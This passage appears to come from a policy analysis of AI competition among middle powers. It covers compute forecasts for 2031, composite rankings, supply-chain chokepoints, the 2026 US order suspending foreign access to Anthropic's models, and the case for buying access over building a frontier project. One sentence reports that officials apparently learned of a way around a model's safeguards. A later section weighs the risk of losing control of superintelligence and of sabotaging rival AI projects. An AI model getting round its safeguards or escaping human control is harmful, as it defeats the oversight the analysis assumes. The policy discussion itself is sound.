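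Stanford HAI lists 12 notable models from Google in 2025, including DeepMind's, and only one from the UK, so it evidently doesn't treat most of Google's models as British. If all 12 were joint British and American work, the UK's total could reach 13 with full credit for each model, or seven with half credit. Either total would exceed South Korea's five.

Whether Google DeepMind counts as British or American should depend on the question. Its London office is a British strength when judging where the skills are, and BCG ranks the UK third for notable models and influential papers since the 1950s. But Google decides which models to release, and they run mostly on chips that Google designs and owns, so Google DeepMind should count as American when judging what a country could do without American consent. The UK would then have no developer clearly comparable to Mistral or LG.

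### Building plans in the Gulf and Europe

Voronoi (2025) ranks the UAE second in compute and Saudi Arabia third, but only because it counts planned data centers. Without the two large planned projects described earlier, the UAE's total falls to about 600,000 H100-equivalents, and some of that capacity may also have been planned rather than built.

The UAE's plans center on a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi with links to American companies. At the efficiency of Nvidia's B200 chips, 600,000 H100-equivalents would need a little over half a gigawatt, so the UAE's compute in 2025 was at most about a tenth of what the campus would add. The share is probably lower, since newer chips do more work per watt.

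Saudi Arabia has announced three campuses with a combined 3.5 gigawatts. BCG reports about $33 billion in planned investment through Humain, a company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Humain's partnership with Nvidia covers hundreds of megawatts, only part of the 3.5 gigawatts.

Both countries also face a risk from the war in Iran that European sites don't. In an April newsletter on the war, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the worldwide buildout but could slow data center expansion and disrupt Gulf investment.

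Europe has more AI data center capacity running than the Gulf, but it has also announced much more than it has built. Europe 2031 maintains a database of AI data centers of at least 10 megawatts and expects about 2 gigawatts to be running by the end of 2026, mostly in the Nordic countries. The database has gaps because no complete public list exists and some ordinary data centers also hold AI chips.

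The EU's public program includes 19 "AI factories", shared supercomputers with support services for companies and researchers, which the EU aims to complete by 2027. The EU also plans larger "gigafactories", which the European Commission has described as centers with around 100,000 advanced chips each. With Nvidia's B300 chips, each would have about 250,000 H100-equivalents, somewhat less than the 300,000 at Colossus 1, the American data center that Anthropic rents.

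The EU's InvestAI program is worth €200 billion over several years, while BCG expects American hyperscalers to invest more than three times that amount in 2026 alone.

Private investors may therefore matter more than the EU's program, and many of them are foreign. Japan's SoftBank, for example, plans to invest up to $87 billion in AI infrastructure in France. In a ranking by ownership, that infrastructure could count as Japan's.

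### A forecast for 2031

Europe 2031 combines such announcements with a forecast of the world's total compute. It forecasts about 370 gigawatts by 2031, up from about 30 at the start of 2026.

| Region | Share of world AI compute in 2031 | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| United States | a little under 70% | about 250 |
| China | about 15% | about 56 |
| All countries outside the US, China and Europe | about 11% | about 41 |
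| Europe | just over 5% | about 21 |

The world total is based on the assumption that growth slows from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Europe 2031 projects about 700 of these machines by then. If half of their capacity went to AI chips, they could make enough chips for 390 to 430 gigawatts between 2026 and 2031, so the forecast is physically possible.

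The forecast calculates Europe's share by adding up individual projects, and it assumes most of them will be built. The share rises from about 5 percent now to 8 percent in 2028, then falls as other regions catch up. If companies built only half of the 21 gigawatts, Europe would end up with less than 3 percent.

The starting point may also be too high. Five percent of 30 gigawatts is 1.5 gigawatts, so growing to 2 gigawatts during 2026 is an increase of one third. If the world total grew 2.2-fold over the same year, it would reach 66 gigawatts. Europe would then have about 3 percent and would need a very rapid buildout to reach 8 percent two years later.

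The 11 percent for the remaining countries is even less certain. Projects of a gigawatt or more in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil add up to almost 24 gigawatts. To reach 11 percent, another 17 gigawatts would have to come from smaller or unannounced projects. Europe 2031 acknowledges that the largest projects are riskier in these countries than in the United States or Europe. But even if half of the 24 gigawatts were never built, the group would have about 8 percent of the world total, still more than Europe.

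The Chinese and American shares are the least developed part of the forecast. The Chinese figure follows unpublished work by the AI Futures Project, and the American figure is what remains after subtracting the other shares. Measuring in gigawatts also makes China's share look larger. Europe 2031 puts China's current share at about 11 percent in gigawatts but only 5 percent in H100-equivalents.

If the forecast is right, the third-ranked country will still be far behind the United States and China in 2031. France, with the largest share of Europe's capacity, would have just over 2 percent of the world's AI compute, and the United States would have more than 30 times as much. The UAE's 5-gigawatt campus would add up to 1.4 percent.

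Europe 2031 also describes a more ambitious path on which Europe triples its share to 15 percent. Because chip factories already produce close to their limit, Europe would need chips that would otherwise go to other countries. In the forecast, about 9 percentage points come from the United States' share and 1.5 from China's. To get the chips, Europe would have to attract American companies and use its position in the supply chain as leverage.

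### Composite indexes

Some rankings combine compute and models with many other indicators, and they also differ on which country is third. Tortoise Media's Global AI Index, which uses more than 100 indicators and adjusts some for a country's size, put Singapore third in 2024. Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which covers subjects from research to public opinion and lets users change the weights, put India third in its 2025 edition.

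BCG compares countries on six "enablers", using 19 indicators:

| Enabler | Number of indicators | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 4 | Venture funding, large technology companies' research spending and investment, sovereign wealth |
| Talent | 3 | Leading researchers, leading institutions, size of the AI workforce |
| Intellectual property | 6 | Influential papers, notable models, ECI scores, patents |
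| Data | 2 | Mobile broadband subscriptions and their affordability |
| Energy | 2 | Electricity price, waiting time for a grid connection |
| Compute | 2 | Total data center capacity, access to the most advanced AI chips |

For most indicators, BCG divides a country's value by the highest value in its data, so the leader gets 1 and a country with a tenth as much gets 0.1. It then averages the indicators within each enabler. BCG reasonably argues that competition in supplying AI depends largely on scale, so it does not adjust for population or the size of the economy. This choice helps the EU, which is scored as a bloc, and hurts small countries that do well per person, such as Switzerland and Singapore, which have the most AI researchers and developers per head, according to Stanford HAI.

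Dividing by the American value gives most middle powers scores close to zero. The UK has more than twice as many servers as Canada in MUFG's counts, but the same formula would give them scores of 0.08 and 0.04. Other indicators can therefore decide the order, even when they have little to do with what a country has built.

BCG's compute score includes chip access, which is rated 1 for a country that faces no formal barriers to buying the most advanced chips and 0.75 or 0.5 for countries under American restrictions. A country with full access and hardly any data centers would still get about half the maximum for compute.

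Changing the weights within this enabler shows how much the result depends on chip access. The table assumes 50 gigawatts of data center capacity for the United States and a chip access score of 0.5 for China, the lowest score BCG uses. The last column shows a hypothetical country with 1 gigawatt of capacity and full chip access.

| Weight on data center capacity | US | China | EU | Country with 1 gigawatt |
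|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (BCG's method) | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.02 |

With BCG's equal weights, the EU ranks ahead of China, and the imaginary country scores nearly as high as China with about a thirtieth of China's data centers. With three-quarters of the weight on capacity, China ranks second and the EU third. The higher weight on capacity better reflects current computing power, since access to chips only becomes computing power once someone has bought and installed them. BCG's equal weights better show which countries could expand quickly.

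The ranking also depends on how the enablers are weighted, which BCG's method doesn't specify. If all six had equal weight, a country with an average lead of 0.05 over a rival on the five enablers other than compute would stay ahead unless the rival led by more than 0.25 on compute. No middle power in BCG's comparison could lead another with full chip access by that much, because their compute scores would all lie between 0.5 and about 0.62. If compute counted for half of the total, the rival would need a compute lead of just over 0.05, so changing the weights alone could change the order of the middle powers.

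### Supply-chain positions

Taiwan and the Netherlands are rarely considered for third place, yet no country could build a large stock of advanced AI chips without them. WireScreen, a company that sells supply-chain data, estimates in *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence* (2026) that Taiwan made about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips in 2025, South Korea about 6 percent, the United States 3 percent and China 1 percent. The American share should rise because TSMC began production at its American expansion in 2025.

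Europe 2031 estimates that EUV machines from the Dutch company ASML could in theory produce enough chips for 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI compute between 2026 and 2031. Europe's planned data centers would use only 2 or 3 percent of that. Europe is therefore in a far stronger position as a supplier of chipmaking machines than as a user of AI chips.

South Korea is a serious candidate for third place on models, and it also has a strength in memory that neither yardstick measures. BCG estimates that it controls roughly 80 percent of the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits Huawei's production. The UK has a smaller strength of this kind through Arm, whose designs are in about half of the general-purpose processing power at the largest hyperscalers.

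These positions give their holders some leverage because other countries can't quickly replace them. But a market share doesn't show who controls it. *AI supply chain country report*, a University of Cambridge study (Liu and Turobov, 2026), divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers with 137 elements and compares the positions of 47 countries and territories. It records where a company has its headquarters separately from where the work takes place.

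The number of supply chain positions a country's companies hold can differ greatly from the number located in the country. Swiss companies hold nine positions, but only one of them involves production or operations in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnam hosts four, including plants that package and test chips for other companies. Liu and Turobov stress that neither a headquarters nor a factory is enough by itself to give a government control.

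Taiwan is in a strong position because TSMC has its headquarters and most of its advanced factories there. Arm, like Google DeepMind, is based in Britain but controlled by a foreign company. SoftBank owns most of Arm, and other firms make the chips that use its designs, often in Taiwan.

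## Working out what the gap means for other countries

To decide how to respond to a lag of six months or a tenfold gap in compute, a government in London or Seoul has to know whether it could close the gap itself and, if it can't, what it could lose by relying on foreign models.

### Whether a third country could catch up

OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. To match that, Britain would need about 680,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips. At the efficiency of a B200 cluster, those chips would draw about 1.6 gigawatts, more than a typical nuclear power plant produces.

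The EU's gigafactory program gives an idea of the price. In July 2026 the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven gigafactories, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The Commission is offering up to €10 billion of public money and hopes to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. Seven gigafactories with 100,000 B300s each would have 1.75 million H100-equivalents, so €30 billion (about $35 billion) would buy roughly what OpenAI had.

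Britain could afford that. Its government spends a little under £1.4 trillion (about $1.8 trillion) a year, and $35 billion is about 2 percent of that. But the computing power would arrive late. The EU expects its first gigafactories to open around mid-2028. By then, if OpenAI's compute grows only as fast as world chip sales, 2.5-fold a year, the company will have about ten times as much as all seven centers combined. Britain would take even longer. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that a large British data center typically takes 34 months from approval to running chips, so a site approved today would open in autumn 2029.

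Keeping up with the frontier as it advances costs far more. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who co-wrote a plan for promoting American AI exports, estimates that a competitive project would cost about $500 billion over four years. He called this an educated guess in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. That is $125 billion a year, enough to rent about 7 million H100-equivalents around the clock at $2 an hour each. They would draw nearly 7 gigawatts, while London uses less than 5 on average. If Britain paid for the project alone, the annual cost would equal about 7 percent of its government spending, or one and a half times its defense budget.

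A coalition could afford the project much more easily. Leicht imagines one of Europe, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea. The US National Security Strategy puts the combined output of America's allies and partners, a slightly broader group, at $35 trillion a year. The project would cost about 0.36 percent of that. If each country paid in proportion to its economy, Britain's share would be about $14 billion a year, or a sixth of what it spends on defense.

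Every strategy cheaper than owning a frontier model relies on an uncertain assumption, such as that the US government will stay generous or that the frontier matters less than people fear. Leicht thinks a country that wants certainty has to own a frontier model.

Leicht doubts that any finance ministry would pay for a speculative project with no clear customers. Europe's record on joint technology projects is mixed. Airbus succeeded with a balance sheet, clear responsibility for delivery and binding orders from airlines. Gaia-X, a plan for a shared European cloud, had a standards association, little capital and no product that any one party had to deliver. After years of work, it had produced no competitor to the large American cloud providers.

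Chips are a more basic problem. Noetra, a Japanese project with 44 companies and organizations as investors, plans to build models for robots and factories on about 27,500 of Nvidia's new Rubin chips. A frontier project would need many times more, and the United States can restrict their export. A coalition building its own model to protect itself against an American cut-off would therefore still need American permission. Its main protection would be that the United States also needs European lithography machines and Korean memory.

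Aiming slightly lower doesn't save much. A developer that works independently but finishes four months after the leader spends nearly as much and never has the best product to sell. It could spend less by learning from the leader's models, but it would then depend on access to them. The US government might also object if the coalition published its models. Terrorists and hostile states would then have each new capability within months, and American companies would have only those months to earn back their investment.

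On these figures, no single middle power can reach the frontier. A coalition could afford to try, but its members would have to agree on how to share the costs, sites and control of the model, and they would need a steady supply of chips from the country they wanted to be independent of. Reed, the interviewer, sums up Leicht's view as "it probably won't happen".

### What dependence costs

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order included foreigners inside the United States, even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

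The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic, which wanted the order lifted, believed officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws without a workaround. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Reed cites a different explanation from *Wired*, which reported that the order came partly because Anthropic had given the Korean company SK Telecom access to Mythos, and US officials alleged that the company had ties to China.

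On June 26, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026). Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that the group had around 100 organizations, all American. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and by July 1 Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide (Fortune, 2026).

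Most foreign businesses lost little. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so a customer who went back to an older Claude model for 19 days was no worse off than at the start of June. American competitors lost the model too, and Leicht pointed out while the order was still in force that a ban covering every market puts no country at a disadvantage. The later decision to let American organizations have Mythos 5 first favored the United States, but only for a few days.

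Delays matter more for models that can find and exploit software flaws. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Mythos 5, to a closed group called Project Glasswing. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) counts 12 named partners, mainly US technology companies and banks, and more than 40 unnamed organizations. The Next Web's *Mythos goes to Tokyo* reported in May that Japan's three largest banks were about to become the first Japanese members. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. Hatz, Wan and Andersson Lipcsey (2026) say Europe was admitted on June 2 and list NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency among the recipients of Mythos 5. The recipients had access for ten days before the order ended it.

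The first 50 or so partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. If attackers get comparable tools six to 12 months after the first defenders do, an organization that gains access two months late has four to ten months to repair its systems. One that gains access eight months late has at most four months, and attackers may have the tools before it does. Countries outside the group benefit when its members fix software that everybody uses, but nobody else will check the software that runs a country's own tax office or power grid.

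In addition to the June order, Washington asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department can still withdraw access to Anthropic's models. In *Cut Off*, Leicht expects access to frontier models to become scarce and selective.

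In an essay on importing AI, Leicht describes three risks. The first is that a supplier raises prices or quietly offers a weaker version, and a buyer can protect itself by keeping the ability to switch. The second is that a supplier short of chips rations foreign customers in favor of domestic ones. This is harder to guard against because buyers can't stockpile AI services as they can oil, but buying from data centers in several countries helps. The third and worst is a complete cut-off, which Leicht considers unlikely because it would ruin the exporting companies and their government's credibility. No affordable policy removes that risk entirely.

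How much a cut-off harms a country depends on which other models it can use. In *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), Michael Aaron Cody argues that the order was hard to sustain while comparable models were available elsewhere. Two weeks after the order ended, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model only about five months behind the best American models.

That alternative depends on decisions in Beijing. In April, ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* reported that Alibaba and Z.ai were keeping some leading models closed because they needed revenue. In July, China's Commerce Ministry met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, according to a Reuters report cited by CNAS (2026). Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect China to release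 basic models freely, review frontier ones for security and keep the most sensitive ones within China. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that observers have predicted a crackdown since January 2025 but that open releases have continued.

No government can take back a model that people have already downloaded. K3's 2.8 trillion parameters fill about 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits each, so about a dozen B300s can run one copy. Any middle power can afford that for its most important services, though running enough copies for a whole economy would take far more chips. A country that has downloaded the model will keep at least that level of AI if it is cut off, but the model falls further behind each month unless someone releases a better one.

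### Buying access, pooling and bargaining

Chatham House, a London think tank, describes four options for middle powers. They can align with one superpower, share resources with one another, specialize in something others need, or hedge by using several suppliers.

Leicht favors alignment in which a country buys frontier AI rather than trying to build it. Leicht objects to national champions such as Mistral partly for political reasons. A government that has put hundreds of millions into one will be slow to admit failure, and may push its own offices and companies to use a weaker product. Leicht would keep such developers only as a fallback that several allies share.

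To make imports dependable, Leicht proposes "compute for access". A country hosts data centers for an American lab, which is short of chips to serve its customers. In return, the lab guarantees that the country's businesses can buy the same models as American businesses, at the same time. If the US government later wanted to restrict exports, the lab would lobby for an exception to protect its contract and its large investment.

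Speed is the main difficulty. Leicht thinks a lab would want about a gigawatt within one to two years. Of the ten countries that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy studied, only the UAE and the United States typically finish even a 100-megawatt site within 24 months. South Korea takes 40 months and Germany 42. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy calculate that each year of delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center about $550 million over its life. At that rate, Britain's ten-month disadvantage would cost about $460 million per 100 megawatts, or $4.6 billion for a gigawatt. Faster permits and grid connections would therefore improve Britain's offer more than subsidized electricity would.

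Such a deal would secure access to ordinary commercial models but not to restricted ones like Mythos 5. Leicht expects that countries seeking the restricted models will have to meet American security standards, including limits on ties with China. Washington may also restrict access below that level. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) advised the US government to keep frontier training in the United States and its closest allies and to offer other partners "subfrontier" compute. It named Britain and Australia as frontier partners, so they could expect to gain more from aligning with the United States than Brazil or India could.

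Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy want governments to organize this exchange through a US-led coalition of democracies. They argue that the United States will run short of electricity and public tolerance for data centers, while its allies have spare land, power and capital. They compare a bloc of host countries to OPEC, the oil exporters' group, and think even a single-digit share of the world's computing power would give the bloc leverage if it could credibly threaten to take that share offline.

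This leverage is limited, as the paper acknowledges, because a foreign company's data center remains largely under foreign control and its models soon fall behind without the developer's updates. The coalition also depends on Washington wanting partners with views of their own. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter telling governments that they can't combine Pax Silica, the American supply-chain alliance, with "duplicative" initiatives that conflict with US expectations. The apparent target was China's rival organization, but the wording could also cover a group of middle powers. Reuters, which reported the draft, couldn't establish whether the department would send it.

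Brookings would prefer that Europe, Japan and South Korea pool what requires scale, such as large training runs and computing centers, while each country keeps control of its own applications. This is meant to give them enough choice to avoid subordination. Brookings sees the best opening in AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and other critical systems, where buyers care who controls the software and may reject a cheaper Chinese product.

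The program's weak point is funding. Brookings estimates that even this narrower program would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while existing European and national funding could plausibly provide tens of billions. Brookings therefore suggests using public purchasing. EU authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year. If they committed half a percent of that to the coalition's products, they would match all the public money in the gigafactory tender every year. But trade rules limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, so the coalition would have to rely on national security exceptions.

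Hedging is less demanding for other governments. Japan, for example, uses American chips and frontier models but also pays for Japanese-language models of its own. Chatham House thinks this approach suits technically strong countries that can afford to run several systems side by side. It warns that using several suppliers costs more than using one and can make all of the suppliers suspicious.

Specialization gives a country something to bargain with. In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, Leicht argues that AI multiplies what an economy can already do. If it triples a factory's output, an ally with many factories becomes three times as useful to the United States in its competition with China. Dutch lithography machines are already a specialty of this kind. Energy could become another, and Chatham House thinks it may offer middle powers their strongest leverage if power supply becomes the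 main bottleneck by 2030.

A country can also make the mistake of letting its specialty be sold abroad. Chatham House calls Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, for a little over $500 million, a major strategic loss for Britain.

Forethought proposes using these advantages much more aggressively. Middle powers would help the United States against China and demand access to frontier AI in return, for their armed forces as well as their companies. If Washington refused, they would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. The essay concedes that few politicians would consider this today.

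The threat has practical problems too. US rules already cover some foreign-made equipment that uses American technology. The United States could respond with its own chip controls or by withdrawing military protection. An embargo would work slowly, since the lithography machines already in Taiwan and Arizona would keep running. Leicht's *The Awareness Gap* calls limits on Dutch exports a "desperation move" that may not serve the Netherlands' interests. Only the few countries with a real chokepoint can make the threat.

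### Whether the first superintelligence would decide everything

These strategies assume that a middle power will still have something to bargain with, but Forethought takes seriously the possibility that it won't. It thinks American companies will probably build superintelligence first, and suggests that the United States might then produce 99 percent of the world's output.

For that to happen, American output would have to grow 280-fold, assuming the rest of the world's output did not grow. The United States now produces about $30 trillion a year and the rest of the world about $85 trillion. The growth would take about eight years if the American economy doubled every year, and more than 20 if it grew by 30 percent a year, which is already far faster than any large economy has managed. Other countries would have that time to buy the technology, copy it or organize against it.

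A state could achieve military dominance before it produced 99 percent of world output. It might need only a short lead if it could disable its rivals' weapons and networks. But it would have to trust an untested AI system in a conflict with nuclear powers and build whatever the system designed. A software lead would have to be large to outweigh China's far greater number of factory robots, unless the state could use it directly in cyberattacks.

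The rival would also have a reason to act first. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if one major power tried to build a system that could dominate its rivals, the others would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, with strikes on data centers. They expect this threat to produce a standoff similar to nuclear deterrence, which they call "mutual assured AI malfunction".

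This is partly plausible, because analysts can follow construction at the largest data centers in satellite images, and Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March 2026. But deterrence also requires a rival to know when a project has become dangerous, and better methods can produce months of progress without changing how a data center looks from above. A developer could also spread its work over many sites, and a failed attack could start the war it was meant to prevent. A middle power that hosts data centers gains leverage but also puts targets on its own territory.

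Forethought suggests that allies could use that vulnerability by demanding a way to destroy American data centers if Washington broke a deal to exchange chips for AI access. It's hard to imagine the United States agreeing, and such a mechanism would be an obvious target for China or criminals.

Middle powers could instead press for limits on AI development. Forethought proposes that they make two demands if the United States seems on course for total dominance. The first is a pause or slowdown, which Forethought expects would be temporary, and which it expects the United States to refuse if the risk of losing control of the AI looks small. The second is that superintelligence refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty, which would still let the United States become as rich as it liked.

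That promise would be very hard to verify. Inspectors could check how a developer trained a model, but they would also have to establish that no one could later retrain it, replace it or switch it off. To make the promise binding, Americans would have to hand over permanent control to a machine. A more realistic approach would begin with smaller requests, such as publishing the rules that govern AI in the US armed forces and designing military AI to obey international law. Forethought advises making these requests early, because middle powers will have less leverage as the American lead grows.

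### Adoption against the frontier

Another view is that the frontier matters much less than this suggests. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity. They expect its economic effects to take decades, because organizations have to change how they work before they benefit much from a new technology.

Some evidence from the market supports worrying less about the frontier. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), an investor predicts that open-weight models will eventually handle 95 percent of businesses' requests, and Raffi Krikorian of Mozilla says that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. These are only one forecast and one executive's impression, but they are consistent with the small lag in everyday coding.

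A simple formula shows what a lag costs if AI behaves like a normal technology:

yearly cost of a lag = national output × yearly gain from AI × lag in years

Britain's economy produces about $4 trillion a year. If AI adds 1 percent to output each year, a permanent eight-month lag in models costs Britain about $27 billion a year. If British organizations instead take five years longer than American ones to put the same models to use, the cost is about $200 billion a year, over seven times as much.

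Leicht accepts that adoption matters but thinks this picture leaves out competition. High-frequency traders pay heavily to be microseconds faster because the fastest firm takes the whole trade. If AI made more industries work like that, a company with a slightly weaker model could lose its customers, not just a few months of growth. Defense against cyberattacks already looks somewhat like this. The formula suits hospitals and offices much better than security agencies. A country can reasonably rely on cheap open-weight models for most work while paying for frontier access where it faces an opponent.

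### A worked judgment for Britain

Britain can buy American models today, so its share of a pooled frontier project, about $14 billion a year, works as insurance. It pays off only while Britain can't buy them. Suppose Britain would then fall back on the best open-weight model, and that the project always matches the frontier. The share of the time that Britain would have to be cut off for the project to break even is:

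break-even share = yearly cost of the project ÷ yearly cost of the lag

| Yearly gain from AI | Fallback 4 months behind | 8 months behind | 24 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of output | Never breaks even | 54% | 18% |
| 3% of output | 36% | 18% | 6% |
| 5% of output | 21% | 11% | 4% |

In 2026 Britain lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days, about 5 percent of the year. At the measured lag of four to eight months, a loss of that size wouldn't justify the project in any row of the table. The project might also fail, and if it had a one in three chance of matching the frontier, every percentage in the table would triple.

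Britain should therefore buy access. Its AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and that kind of cooperation could also earn it access to restricted models. Its record with data centers is weaker. The technology deal it signed with the United States stalled after Washington brought food standards into the talks, and OpenAI pulled back from its part, citing copyright rules and energy prices. Contracts with several labs would be safer than one agreement with Washington. Britain should also keep downloaded open-weight models running on domestic chips for essential services, and put most of its effort into adoption.

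What Britain could offer in the bargain would depend on construction time. The government hopes its AI Growth Zones will cut up to five years from the wait for a grid connection. If that shortened the typical project from 34 months to under 24, Britain could credibly offer a gigawatt of compute in exchange for access. If not, it would have to rely on its security expertise.

An end to Chinese open-weight releases would change less than one might expect, because Britain could still use models from a developer such as Mistral or LG, probably eight to 12 months behind. If AI adds 1 percent a year, the project would break even only if Britain were cut off at least a third of the time. A long American ban that exempted American companies would be a much stronger reason to join, since Britain would go longer without access and suffer more damage from competition.

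The largest change would come if the leader sped up its own research. In the earlier example of a lab that triples its pace for a year, the follower ends up 32 months from the leader's level. If AI were also adding 5 percent a year to output, a successful project would pay for itself even if Britain lost access for only ten days a year. But the project would take about four years, so Britain would have to commit the money well before anyone could measure a gap of that size.
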